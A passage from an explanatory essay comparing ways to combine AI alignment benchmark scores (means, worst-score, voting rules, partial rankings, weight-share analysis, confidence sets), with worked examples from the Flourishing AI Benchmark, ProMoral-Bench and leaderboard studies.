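| Geometric mean | 49 | 2 | Each measure has a true zero, and equal percentage changes cancel out |
| Harmonic mean | 54 | 4 | The measures share both a zero and a unit |
| Worst score | 70 | Unlimited | The same number means the same level on every measure |

The arithmetic mean suits a composite that estimates a single trait, because a low score on one measure may be chance error that the others correct. The geometric and harmonic means suit components that are each of little use without the others. An image generator that never produces anything violent is of little use if it ignores the prompt, which is a good reason for SPQR's harmonic mean. Both means still allow some compensation. In the example, a 30-point lead on honesty offsets a 21-point deficit on care under the geometric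 mean and a 16-point deficit under the harmonic mean.

The worst-score rule ranks each model by its lowest score, so high scores on other measures cannot make up for it. This may be right where a failure of any kind is serious. But a single unreliable measure can decide a model's rank, and adding measures can lower a model's score but never raise it.

### Rules that use only the order

Win rate is based on the Borda count, which is the number of wins a model has over other models. Strengths can offset weaknesses, but how much they offset depends on how many other models score in between. Passing three closely bunched models by a single point adds three times as much to the count as beating one model by 20 points. Under pairwise majority, a model that wins narrowly on three of five measures ranks above one that wins by a wide margin on the other two.

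The mathematician John Kemeny proposed a rule that always gives a coherent ranking, even when majorities form a cycle. For each possible ranking, it counts how many times a measure orders a pair of models the other way, then selects the ranking with the lowest count. In the cycle from Zhang and Hardt's nine tasks, with majorities of 6 to 3, 7 to 2 and 5 to 4, the order 1, 2, 3 contradicts 3 + 2 + 5 = 10 results. The next best order, 2, 3, 1, contradicts 12, so Kemeny's rule selects 1, 2, 3 and overrides the narrowest majority.

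The aggregation rule does not satisfy the independence condition. If the evaluator had tested only models 1 and 3, model 3 would have ranked first. Including model 2 puts model 1 above model 3.

### Lexical priority and near-ties

An evaluator might soften lexical priority by treating small gaps as ties, but this can produce a cycle. Suppose safety comes first, safety gaps of less than 2 points count as ties, and helpfulness decides those ties:

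| Model (invented scores) | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 |
| B | 88.5 | 85 |
| C | 87 | 90 |

C beats B and B beats A, both on helpfulness. But A beats C on safety, because their safety scores differ by 3 points. Sorting the safety scores into fixed bands, such as 85 to 90, would prevent this cycle, though two models 0.1 points apart could then fall into different bands.

### Eight decided pairs and two open ones

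The table shows the results of applying six rules to the scores from Jiao and colleagues. For pairwise majority, each model's result is the number of models it beats minus the number that beat it.

| Rule | Claude | GPT-4o | DeepSeek | Gemini | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 90.85 | 90.00 | 86.125 | 86.075 | 75.78 |
| Geometric mean | 90.84 | 89.98 | 86.10 | 86.06 | 75.75 |
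| Harmonic mean | 90.83 | 89.97 | 86.08 | 86.05 | 75.72 |
| Worst score | 88.9 | 87.6 | 83.7 | 84.5 | 72.8 |
| Borda count | 14 | 14 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Pairwise majority | 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 | −4 |

In eight pairs, one model dominates the other, and every rule ranks the dominant model higher. The rules disagree only about the order of Claude and GPT-4o and the order of DeepSeek and Gemini. Lexical priority reproduces the order of whichever measure has priority.

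Four rankings tie under Kemeny's rule, each contradicting 4 of the 40 comparisons. One of them matches the ranking by arithmetic mean, which puts Claude first and DeepSeek third. None of the four measures produces that ranking by itself.

No other rule based only on rankings can break the ties if it treats all measures alike and all models alike. Two measures give one order and two give the other. Swapping the names Claude and GPT-4o, and also DeepSeek and Gemini, turns each order into the other, so the table of rankings stays the same. The rule must then give the same result after the swap, which is possible only if Claude ties with GPT-4o and DeepSeek ties with Gemini. The published places of these four models therefore depend entirely on the margins.

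The three means agree because each model's scores are close together. For scores like these, the geometric mean is roughly:

geometric mean = arithmetic mean − variance / (2 × arithmetic mean)

DeepSeek's scores have a variance of 3.93, compared with 2.39 for Gemini's. The penalty for unevenness is therefore 0.023 points for DeepSeek and 0.014 for Gemini, which reduces DeepSeek's lead from 0.05 to 0.04.

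Subtracting 72 from every score doesn't change the variances or DeepSeek's lead in the arithmetic mean. All the scores stay positive, since the lowest is LLaMA's 72.8 for consistency. But the means fall to about 14, so the geometric mean's penalties for variance grow to about 0.14 for DeepSeek and 0.08 for Gemini. Gemini's geometric mean is now higher than DeepSeek's, at 13.991 against 13.989.

Gemini takes the lead only when the evaluator subtracts more than about 71.3 points, and few people would argue that a score of 72 is almost worthless. But subtracting 8 points from foundation alignment alone also puts Gemini ahead, much as moving that measure's zero point did under the arithmetic mean.

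The worst-score rule is just as sensitive to small changes here. It ranks Gemini by its dilemma score of 84.5 and DeepSeek by its consistency score of 83.7. If slightly easier questions had raised every model's consistency score by one point, DeepSeek's worst score would have been 84.7, and it would have ranked above Gemini. The same change would not have altered the order under the arithmetic mean.

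### A geometric mean over seven dimensions of flourishing

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) explains its choice of the geometric mean more fully than most work that uses it. Its Flourishing AI Benchmark scores models on character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. The benchmark comes from Gloo, a company that builds data and AI tools for faith-based and mission-driven organisations, according to Axios' *Boulder-based Gloo evaluates AI on faith values* (2026).

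The first six dimensions come from Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program. He regards a religious community as a pathway to flourishing, but not as a principal component of it. Hilliard and colleagues added faith and spirituality because they are central to millions of lives, and because the Barna Group, which researches faith and culture, had found that people active in a church tend to flourish more.

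The benchmark has 1,229 questions. More than three-quarters have a correct answer, and many of these come from professional exams or MMLU. The others ask for advice, such as "How can I tell if I am isolating myself too much?" For each dimension, a judge model such as GPT-4o mini plays an expert and marks the answer against yes-or-no items, including whether the advice is actionable. Judges for dimensions other than the question's own also score the answer if they consider it relevant. A reply about retirement savings that suggests talking to one's family can therefore earn marks for relationships.

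Each dimension has three scores: one for the questions with correct answers, one for its own advice questions, and one for relevant answers to other dimensions' questions. The dimension's score is the geometric mean of these three, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimension scores.

Hilliard and colleagues base their choice of aggregation rule on VanderWeele's definition of flourishing as "a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good". They don't want strength in one area to mask weakness in another. Of the 28 models they tested, OpenAI's o3 came first with 72, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 68 and Grok 3 with 67. None reached the target of 90, which the researchers call somewhat arbitrary. Faith was the lowest dimension for every model, with an average score of 35 and a high of 43, from o3.

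The choice of mean across the seven dimensions hardly affects the ranking. Taking the arithmetic mean of the published dimension scores reverses 4 of the 378 pairs of models and leaves the top seven in place. In one of the reversed pairs, DeepSeek-R1 passes Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The most balanced models are mostly also the best. For example, o3 beats Gemini 2.5 Flash on all seven dimensions.

The geometric mean matters more within the dimensions. If an evaluator averages all 21 underlying scores arithmetically, the top three stay the same, but GPT-4.5 Preview falls from fourth to eighth and DeepSeek-V3 rises from 13th to ninth. Most of the difference comes from the character questions with correct answers, which ask whether the narrator of a short scenario does something clearly wrong. GPT-4.5 Preview got 56% of them right and DeepSeek-V3 got 18%. Under the geometric mean, raising a score from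 18 to 36 helps as much as raising another from 45 to 90.

### Whether zero means nothing

Each character question offers four options, so a model that guessed at random would get about 25% right, and a score of 0% is not a true zero. Eleven of the 28 models scored below 25%, and GPT-4o mini scored 6%. Results so far below chance suggest a problem with how the models read or answered the questions, and the geometric mean magnifies its effect.

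If zero instead meant "no better than guessing", GPT-4.1, which scored 25%, would get zero for these questions. Its character and overall scores would then also be zero, although it ranks seventh in the published results. The eleven models below 25% would have negative scores, for which the geometric mean doesn't make sense.

The advice questions use a different zero point. The judge's marks for an answer add up to between −103 and 32.5, including −100 for promoting harmful behaviour. The researchers set negative totals to zero and rescale the rest from 0 to 100, so a dangerous answer and an unhelpful refusal both score zero.

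Suppose a model gives nine answers worth 26 marks each, or 80 out of 100. A tenth has the same merits but also promotes something harmful, so its total is −74 marks. Raising that negative total to zero makes the model's average 72 out of 100 instead of 49. Hilliard and colleagues chose the geometric mean partly to penalise harmful models heavily, but it is applied to the 72, after the scoring has already averaged the harmful answer with the good ones.

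Where zero is set also determines how unbalanced the models look. The models averaged 39 for faith and 86 for health, each on its own advice questions. If zero stood for the worst possible total, −103, these averages would become about 85 and 97 (ignoring answers that the researchers had raised to zero), and the geometric mean would penalise the gap much less.

The researchers' zero point has some merit, since an answer that gives no support for flourishing is a natural starting point. The geometric mean also has an advantage when judges differ in strictness. If a stricter judge halved every faith score, each model's overall score would fall by about 9%, and their ranking would stay the same.

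A low faith score alone can keep a model below the target of 90. A model with o3's faith score of 43 and a perfect 100 on everything else would still get only 88.6. Without the faith dimension, o3's score would rise from 72 to 78. The finding that every model falls short therefore depends partly on how strictly the judges mark faith and on the decision to include it.

The definition of flourishing gives a good reason to penalise a model that fails people in one part of life. But it doesn't set a threshold for failure on each scale, and it fits the harmonic mean and the worst-score rule equally well. The worst-score rule would rank the benchmark's models on faith alone and move Claude 3.7 Sonnet from eighth to second.

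### The 2026 editions

In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026) cut the question set to 807 after an expert panel reviewed it. The share of questions with correct answers fell to about 43%. They scored 20 models twice, once by general criteria and once by Christian ones, using the same questions and geometric mean. Scores were about 17 points lower by the Christian criteria, and 31 points lower on faith.

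Skytland and colleagues defend the geometric mean with the theological premise that flourishing requires "holistic coherence across domains". A Christian reader may find this more convincing than an appeal to psychology, but it doesn't solve the problem that a zero in one dimension makes the overall score zero. They also write that the geometric mean prevents strength in one dimension from compensating for weakness in another, but it only makes compensation harder. In the 2025 results, Grok 3 scored lower than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on faith, meaning and character, but ranked higher because of its other scores.

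By June 2026 the benchmark covered 36 models, according to Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative Insights Report* (2026). Four OpenAI models, including GPT-5.5 Pro, led the general ranking with scores of 83 to 84. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 70 on the Christian criteria, eight points behind GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.2. Changing the criteria thus moved the leaders far more than switching from the geometric to the arithmetic mean had moved the 2025 leaders.

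Five models took the test in both December and June. GPT-5.1's accuracy on the character questions fell from 83% to 37% in the general version, although Gloo had kept the same configuration. If the overall score still combines 21 equally weighted parts, this drop alone would lower it by nearly 4%. Gloo acknowledges a continuing problem with these questions and plans to improve them. The judges' ratings also changed. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini rated 39% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers to other dimensions' questions as relevant to faith, up from 24%, and Gloo doesn't know why.

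### How voting rules changed older leaderboards

Researchers had tried to replace the arithmetic mean before anyone applied these rules to values. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *VOTE'N'RANK*, objected that it lets good results on some tasks make up for bad results on others, and that it adds up metrics with different meanings. They offered eight voting rules instead:

| Rule | How it chooses |
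|---|---|
| Plurality | Most first places |
| Borda | One point for each rival beaten on each task |
| Dowdall | 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on |
| Threshold | Fewest last places, then fewest places in the last two, and so on |
| Baldwin | Removes the system with the lowest Borda score and recounts until one is left |
| Condorcet | The system that beats every other by majority, if there is one |
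| Copeland | Most rivals beaten minus rivals lost to |
| Minimax | Smallest worst defeat |

They left out Kemeny's rule because finding its ranking is NP-hard. Five models have only 120 possible rankings, few enough to check one by one, but 20 models have more than two quintillion.

The researchers re-ranked the systems, along with human performance, on GLUE, on its harder successor SuperGLUE and on VALUE, a set of tasks about videos. On GLUE, most rules picked the same winner as the arithmetic mean, but humans rose 13 places to second under Dowdall. On SuperGLUE, humans came first under Plurality, Dowdall and Copeland, and tied for first with the ERNIE system under Minimax. There was no Condorcet winner.

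These results mattered because many people thought machines had overtaken humans on both benchmarks. Humans were the best at several tasks, and rules that reward first places or majority wins gave them more credit for this than the mean did. Systems such as BERT and T5 are now long out of date, but the rules still treat a competitor whose performance varies across tasks the same way.

The voting rules also had drawbacks. Rofin and colleagues started with two random GLUE systems and added the others one at a time. The additions changed the order of the original two about eight times on average under Borda, about three times under Copeland, and never under the arithmetic mean. Plurality left 25 of the 30 GLUE systems tied with others.

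The choice of weights also remained open. Ten of the 22 SuperGLUE systems could rank first or tie for first under some set of weights. T5 could do so with half the weight on each of two reading tasks and none on the rest.

### When the choice of rule matters little

All the rules put two models in the same order when one dominates the other, meaning it scores higher on every measure. With four unrelated measures, one model in a pair dominates the other about one time in eight, and with seven, one time in 64. Dominance is more common when the measures correlate, or when one model is so much stronger overall that it scores higher on all of them. This is why the choice of rule affects the ranking so little in the five-model table. The choice matters more in a composite of many loosely related values, especially among models of similar quality.

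Four aggregation rules agreed in *ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026), which compared ten ways of prompting four models to make moral judgements. Its competence score combines accuracy on ETHICS, accuracy in judging who was in the wrong in disputes from a Reddit forum, and performance on pairs of scenarios that differ by a small edit. Its safety score rewards refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The headline figure is the harmonic mean of these two scores.

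The researchers recalculated the ranking with an arithmetic mean, a geometric mean and a harmonic mean that gave ETHICS half its usual weight. The same three strategies came first, second and third every time, and no strategy moved more than one place.

| Strategy | Competence | Safety | Harmonic mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples with reasons | 0.967 | 0.686 | 0.803 | 0.826 |
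| Five worked examples | 0.948 | 0.695 | 0.802 | 0.821 |
| Giving the model a role | 0.934 | 0.636 | 0.757 | 0.785 |
| Planning before answering | 0.894 | 0.512 | 0.651 | 0.703 |
| Thought experiment | 0.136 | 0.647 | 0.224 | 0.392 |

This stability follows from the scores. The two strategies with worked examples beat all eight others on both competence and safety. Giving the model a role ranks third and beats every strategy below it on both scores, except that the thought experiment is slightly safer. A rule would put the thought experiment third only if it let a lead of 0.011 on safety outweigh a deficit of 0.798 on competence, as lexical priority for safety would.

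Agreement between rules doesn't show that the scores are right. Thomas and colleagues point out that the worked examples came from the same datasets as the test questions, which may have helped the top two strategies. The differences among the top three are also not statistically significant.

When the researchers ranked the four models instead, GPT-4.1 again led on both scores. The other three had exactly opposite orders on competence and safety:

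| Model | Competence | Safety | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.722 | 0.596 | 0.6590 | 0.6560 | 0.596 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.688 | 0.626 | 0.6570 | 0.6563 | 0.626 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.621 | 0.639 | 0.6300 | 0.6299 | 0.621 |

Claude ranks second of the four models under the arithmetic mean, third under the geometric mean and last under the worst-score rule. Thomas and colleagues write that it is also second under their harmonic mean, but in their own figures DeepSeek scores 0.655 and Claude 0.653. They found no statistically significant difference between any two of these three models.

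## Reporting results without forcing a full ranking

Instead of publishing a complete ranking, an evaluator can rank one model above another only when it dominates the other. In the five-model table, this orders every pair except Claude against GPT-4o and DeepSeek against Gemini, the two on which the aggregation rules disagreed.

The result is a *partial ranking* with three levels. Claude and GPT-4o are at the top, DeepSeek and Gemini are in the middle, and LLaMA is at the bottom. Each model ranks above every model on a lower level. Models on the same level are not ranked against each other, which does not mean they are tied. Four of the 120 possible complete rankings fit this partial ranking.

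The partial ranking holds under any positive weights, but it depends on which measures the table includes. If the evaluator kept only reasoning and dilemmas, GPT-4o would dominate Claude, and DeepSeek would dominate Gemini.

### Shares of weightings

For the open pairs, an evaluator can report how often each model leads as the weights vary. This method is called Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis. *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco, 2023) describes the steps. The analyst draws many sets of weights, ranks the options under each, and counts how often each option takes each place and how often it beats each rival.

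To make every possible weighting equally likely, the evaluator can cut a line of length 1 at three random points and use the lengths of the four pieces as weights. Suppose the cuts fall at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. Foundation alignment then gets 20% of the weight, reasoning 30%, consistency 10% and dilemmas 40%. Claude's lead over GPT-4o is:

1.5 × 0.2 − 1.5 × 0.3 + 4.9 × 0.1 − 1.5 × 0.4 = −0.26

GPT-4o therefore comes first under these weights. Across all weightings, Claude leads in about 73%. An exact formula gives this share without any random draws. For each measure on which Claude leads, the evaluator divides Claude's gap by the difference between that gap and each of the other three, and multiplies the three results. The share is the sum of these products:

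(4.9 / 3.4) × (4.9 / 6.4)² + (1.5 / −3.4) × (1.5 / 3.0)² = 0.8448 − 0.1103 = 0.7345

By the same formula, DeepSeek beats Gemini in about 49% of weightings, even though DeepSeek has the higher unweighted mean.

The evaluator can also report what priorities would lead someone to prefer GPT-4o. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) describes the *central weight vector*, which is the average of all the weightings that put an option first. For GPT-4o, this average gives 77% of the weight to reasoning and dilemmas together, 15% to foundation alignment and 8% to consistency.

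A share of 73% is not a 73% probability that Claude is more aligned. It would be one only for an evaluator who thought every weighting equally likely to be right. Arcidiacono and colleagues note that analysts usually make this assumption and that it need not hold. It is not neutral either. In half of the weightings drawn this way, a single measure has more than half of the total weight, which few evaluators would defend. Other ways of drawing the weights give different shares:

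| How the evaluator draws the weights | Claude above GPT-4o | DeepSeek above Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| All weightings equally likely, raw scores | 73% | 49% |
| All weightings equally likely, min-max scores | 71% | 49% |
| At least 10% on every measure, raw scores | 88% | 50% |
| A random split between the numerical and the written pair, equal weights within each | 68% | 51% |

Claude leads in most weightings under every method. DeepSeek and Gemini are so close that the method determines which of them leads more often.

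Some leaderboards already report which results depend on the weights. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* describes the order of its top three models as an artefact of the weights, since one component alone would put Gemma-3-27B first instead of DeepSeek-V3.2. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tests how well 37 language models imitate people answering surveys. Switching to equal weights barely changed its ranking (rank correlation 0.99), but using only two of the five components reduced the correlation to 0.50. Under every weighting tried, a simple statistical model fitted to the human answers beat all the language models. A composite can therefore support a firm conclusion even when most of its ranking is unstable.

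### How often the reported winner is the best

Even with fixed weights, luck affects the order, because a benchmark has a limited number of questions. A different model might have ranked first on another set of equally good questions.

*The Leaderboard Lottery* (ICML 2026) uses *prompt resampling*, drawing a new random set of questions and ranking the models again, to test how often the reported winner is really the best model. In data modelled on the Open LLM Leaderboard, it was the best only 0% to 58% of the time. The proposed remedy is to publish a *confidence set*, a list of all the models that the data can't rule out as the best. The 95% confidence sets contained 8 to 35 models.

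These figures are less worrying for a buyer than they seem. If thirty models are almost equally good, a buyer is unlikely to pick the best one but loses little by picking another. Some leaderboards also have a clear winner. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) computed a confidence set for Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers, and the set contained only one model.

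The winner's score is also likely to be too high, because finishing first among close rivals usually takes some luck. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this *winner's curse* on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks with 173 entries. Two entries tied for first at 79.2%, and the researchers attributed 0.9 points of that score to luck. When they resampled the tasks, the two leaders came first 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, and the third-placed entry 26.4%.

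Xu and colleagues place 13 entries in the top tier, using ranges that cover 80% of each entry's resampled ranks. With 99% ranges, the tier grows to 29. An entry in the second tier isn't necessarily worse than every entry in the first. The ranges in the top tier all include sixth place, so an entry with a range from 7th to 20th would fall into the second tier, even though its range overlaps with the fourth-placed entry's range of 2nd to 13th.

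Small benchmarks do worse. On an instruction-following test with 50 tasks, the estimated inflation was 3.86 points, and 19 of 81 models shared the top tier. Halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks. Some alignment measures, such as the MFQ-30, are even shorter.

Developers can increase the role of luck in a ranking by testing several versions of a model privately and submitting the best. Yang and Chen (2026) report in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that Meta tested 27 versions of Llama 4 before one release. They also checked 394 pairs of adjacent models on the Open LLM Leaderboard and found statistical support for the higher model's lead in only three. The third-place model's lead, one of those three, would lose that support if the developer had chosen from three or more versions. But adjacent models in a list of 395 are bound to be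 close, so the result doesn't mean that the top models are no better than those in the middle.

Repeatedly checking the results also produces false claims, especially if the evaluator stops testing once they look decisive. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally good models and checked the standings 200 times. Methods designed for a 5% false-claim rate produced at least one false claim in 30% to 51% of runs. Their alternative starts with every possible ordering of the models, including ties (541 orderings for five models). As results arrive, it eliminates the orderings that the data contradict and reports only comparisons that hold in all the remaining orderings. The error rate stays below the chosen limit no matter how often the evaluator checks the results.

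### Telling noise from disagreement about values

Asking more questions reduces noise but doesn't resolve disagreements about values, so a report should distinguish between the two. The five-model table has no margins of error. Suppose each score could be one point too high or too low. *Scout* (2026), a framework for teaching programmers about the energy and water that AI uses, has a strict rule that one option ranks above another only if its worst plausible figures are at least as good as the other's best. Under this rule, a model in the table would need to lead another by at least two points on all four measures to rank above it.

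Six of the eight settled pairs pass this test. Claude no longer dominates DeepSeek, because it leads by only 1.7 points on reasoning. GPT-4o no longer dominates Gemini, because it leads by only 1.5 points on foundation alignment and 0.7 on consistency. LLaMA would stay last even if every score could be off by four points.

The two open pairs are open for different reasons. Noise of this size can't explain DeepSeek's 4.4-point lead on reasoning or Gemini's 3.2-point lead on consistency, so their order depends on which measures one values more. GPT-4o's 1.5-point leads over Claude on two measures could be noise, in which case Claude may dominate GPT-4o. More test questions could show whether it does.

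*Scout* distinguishes four possible results of a comparison, which suit alignment scores well:

| Result | Example | What would settle the order |
|---|---|---|
| Supported order | Every other model above LLaMA | Already settled |
| Trade-off | DeepSeek and Gemini | A decision about weights |
| Insufficient evidence | Claude and GPT-4o | More questions, and weights if the trade-off is real |
| Invalid comparison | A model's scores in two editions of the EuroSafeAI index that average different criteria | Scoring both on the same criteria |

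Whether variation between rankings counts as noise or disagreement can depend on what the evaluator wants to measure. Neuhof and Benjamini found in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* that model rankings vary substantially between MMLU subjects. An evaluator who sees the subjects as a sample of general knowledge would treat this variation as noise, while one who cares about law and medicine separately would consider it worth reporting.

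### Partial rankings with many measures

Rodemann and Blocher (2024), in *Partial Rankings of Optimizers*, used dominance to compare three optimizers, the procedures that adjust a neural network during training. They tested each optimizer on eight training problems and recorded the lowest error it reached in a fixed time and the time it took to reach a given error. If one optimizer was better on one criterion and worse on the other, they left the pair unranked.

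This gave eight partial rankings, one per problem. Rodemann and Blocher kept them separate and calculated each one's *depth*, which measures how typical it is of the set. A ranking has high depth if it often lies between the others, meaning it keeps the comparisons they share and adds none that they all lack. The most typical ranking had a depth of 0.65. The least typical, at 0.29, came from training a network on the text of *War and Peace*, where the simplest optimizer beat two refinements of it.

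Someone evaluating models' values could make a partial ranking for each language or population and look for outliers in the same way. If the models rank differently in Russian than in every other language, readers should know, and an average would hide it. But a buyer choosing a model would still have several rankings to reconcile.

Partial rankings also become less informative as the number of measures grows. Each additional unrelated measure halves the chance that one model in a pair dominates the other. With 34 unrelated measures, the number of usable dimensions in *DailyDilemmas*, one model would dominate the other in only about one pair in 8.6 billion. Dominance would be more common if the measures were correlated, but an evaluator who covers many values could easily be unable to rank almost any pairs.

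The method is also easy to exploit. Ties aside, adding a measure can break a dominance relation but never create one. If the five-model table had a fifth measure and LLaMA came first on it, no model would dominate LLaMA any longer. A developer with a weak model would therefore have a reason to lobby for more measures.

Generalised stochastic dominance can rank some pairs of systems that plain dominance leaves unranked. Plain dominance ignores the size of the gaps between scores, while the generalised method uses it on measures where it is meaningful. The method ranks one system above another only if the first does at least as well on average under every way of valuing the scores that fits this information. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022) applied it to eight classifiers and three quality criteria. *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via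 the GSD-Front* proposes reporting the systems that no other system beats under this method. An evaluator still has to decide which gaps have a meaningful size, which is difficult for a judge's grades.

### Pluralistic leaderboards

LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, shows users two anonymous answers and asks which is better. It fits a Bradley–Terry model to these votes, giving each language model a single score. The difference between two scores predicts how often one model beats the other. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) argues that one score can't represent users who want different things.

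Haghtalab and colleagues give an example in which 60% of users rank six models in the order a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. The Bradley–Terry ranking matches the majority's order, so a user from the minority who tries the top three models finds only their three least favourite. The paper also constructs a second population in which each user's favourite is among the top three. Every pair of models has the same result in both populations, so pairwise results alone can't distinguish the two populations.

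Their remedy is *local stability*, which requires that, for every *k*, no more than 1/*k* of users prefer the same excluded model to all of the top *k*. The example fails at *k* = 3, because 40% of users prefer f to each of a, b and c, and the limit is 33%. Moving f to third place fixes this.

Haghtalab and colleagues tested the idea on 20 models with simulated users, whose preferences they based on LMArena's rankings for different kinds of prompt. The Bradley–Terry ranking did not meet the condition for the top four and top five when users within each group had similar tastes. The two new methods met it for every *k*.

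The proven guarantee is much weaker. For a list of *k* models, the proof limits the dissatisfied share to roughly 16/*k*, which is no limit when *k* is 16 or less. Their method for complete rankings raises this limit at least fourfold. The case for using it on a short list therefore depends on the simulations.

An evaluator could treat value frameworks as the voters. In one respect this is easier, because each framework already ranks all the models, while LMArena has to infer its users' preferences from a few votes each. But local stability is too weak to rank models by itself. For example, if the four measures in the five-model table are the voters, the ranking LLaMA, Claude, GPT-4o, DeepSeek, Gemini is locally stable, even though every other model dominates LLaMA. At *k* = 1 the condition allows anything. At *k* = 2, half of the measures rank GPT-4o above both LLaMA and Claude, which is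 exactly the limit. From *k* = 3, no measure ranks an excluded model above all the included ones. An evaluator would therefore also have to require the ranking to respect dominance.

The share of voters that favour a model also means less when the voters are frameworks than when they are users. If 40 per cent of users favour a model, that is a fact about people, but the share of frameworks that favour it depends on how many similar frameworks the evaluator includes.

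Local stability suits a shortlist from which different people choose different models. If a tenth of users are devout and want a model that respects religious authority, a long enough list should include one. Local stability is of little use to a hospital that can license only one chatbot, because that chatbot has to be honest, careful and fair at the same time.

### The case for one number

The hospital has to choose which model to license, and a report that leaves Claude and GPT-4o unranked doesn't settle that choice. Whoever signs the contract will weigh consistency against reasoning anyway, perhaps without noticing. That unstated composite is worse than a stated one because nobody can check its weights or try others. Jiao and colleagues published the four scores behind their composite, so readers can recalculate it and disagree.

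The hospital can give a few definite judgements instead of exact weights. In the method that Arcidiacono and colleagues describe, the analyst then discards all the weightings that contradict those judgements. Suppose the hospital is sure only that a point of consistency is worth at least as much as a point of reasoning. This rules out half of the weightings and nearly settles both open pairs. Claude beats GPT-4o in 95% of the remaining weightings, up from 73%, and Gemini beats DeepSeek in 88%, up from 51%.

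People may still give a published number more authority than its weights justify. *Plausible but Not Valid* lets users set their own weights, which helps those who do, but most will probably keep the default. A more specific label would also help. Readers who see "score for answering patients' questions" instead of "alignment score" are more likely to ask whether the weights suit that purpose than to assume they suit every purpose.

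### What a published ranking should disclose

Each of these items would have exposed or prevented a problem in one of the rankings above:

- **The target, and whose values it represents.** Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 Nano swapped places when a population with slightly higher loyalty, authority and purity scores replaced Norwegians.
- **The exact questions and the order of the options.** When Wasson and colleagues swapped which of two wrongs came first, the result changed in 26 of 30 cases.
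- **Every score before rescaling.** EuroSafeAI describes four criteria but averages three, which readers can discover only because the separate scores are public.
- **Which measures share answers, graders or formats.** The five profiles in *DailyDilemmas* come from the same choices, so their agreement is weak evidence.
- **The normalisation method and its reference points.** Under min-max scaling, removing LLaMA from the table reversed third and fourth place.
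- **The weights as exchange rates, with the point at which the order changes.** Shifting little more than one percentage point of weight between the written and numerical measures puts Gemini above DeepSeek.
- **The aggregation rule, the zero point of each scale and the results under other rules.** Claude Sonnet 4 came second of four models in *ProMoral-Bench* under the arithmetic mean and last under the worst-score rule.
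- **The pairs that dominance settles, and the share of weightings for the rest.** The published composites of DeepSeek and Gemini are both 86.1, which hides that each leads on two measures.
- **Margins of error, results for single questions and the number of versions the developer tried.** GPT-3.5 Turbo came first of 75 models, although its confidence interval overlapped with that of the model in 22nd place.
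- **Changes since the last edition.** GPT-5.1's accuracy on Gloo's character questions fell from 83% to 37% in six months, with the same configuration.
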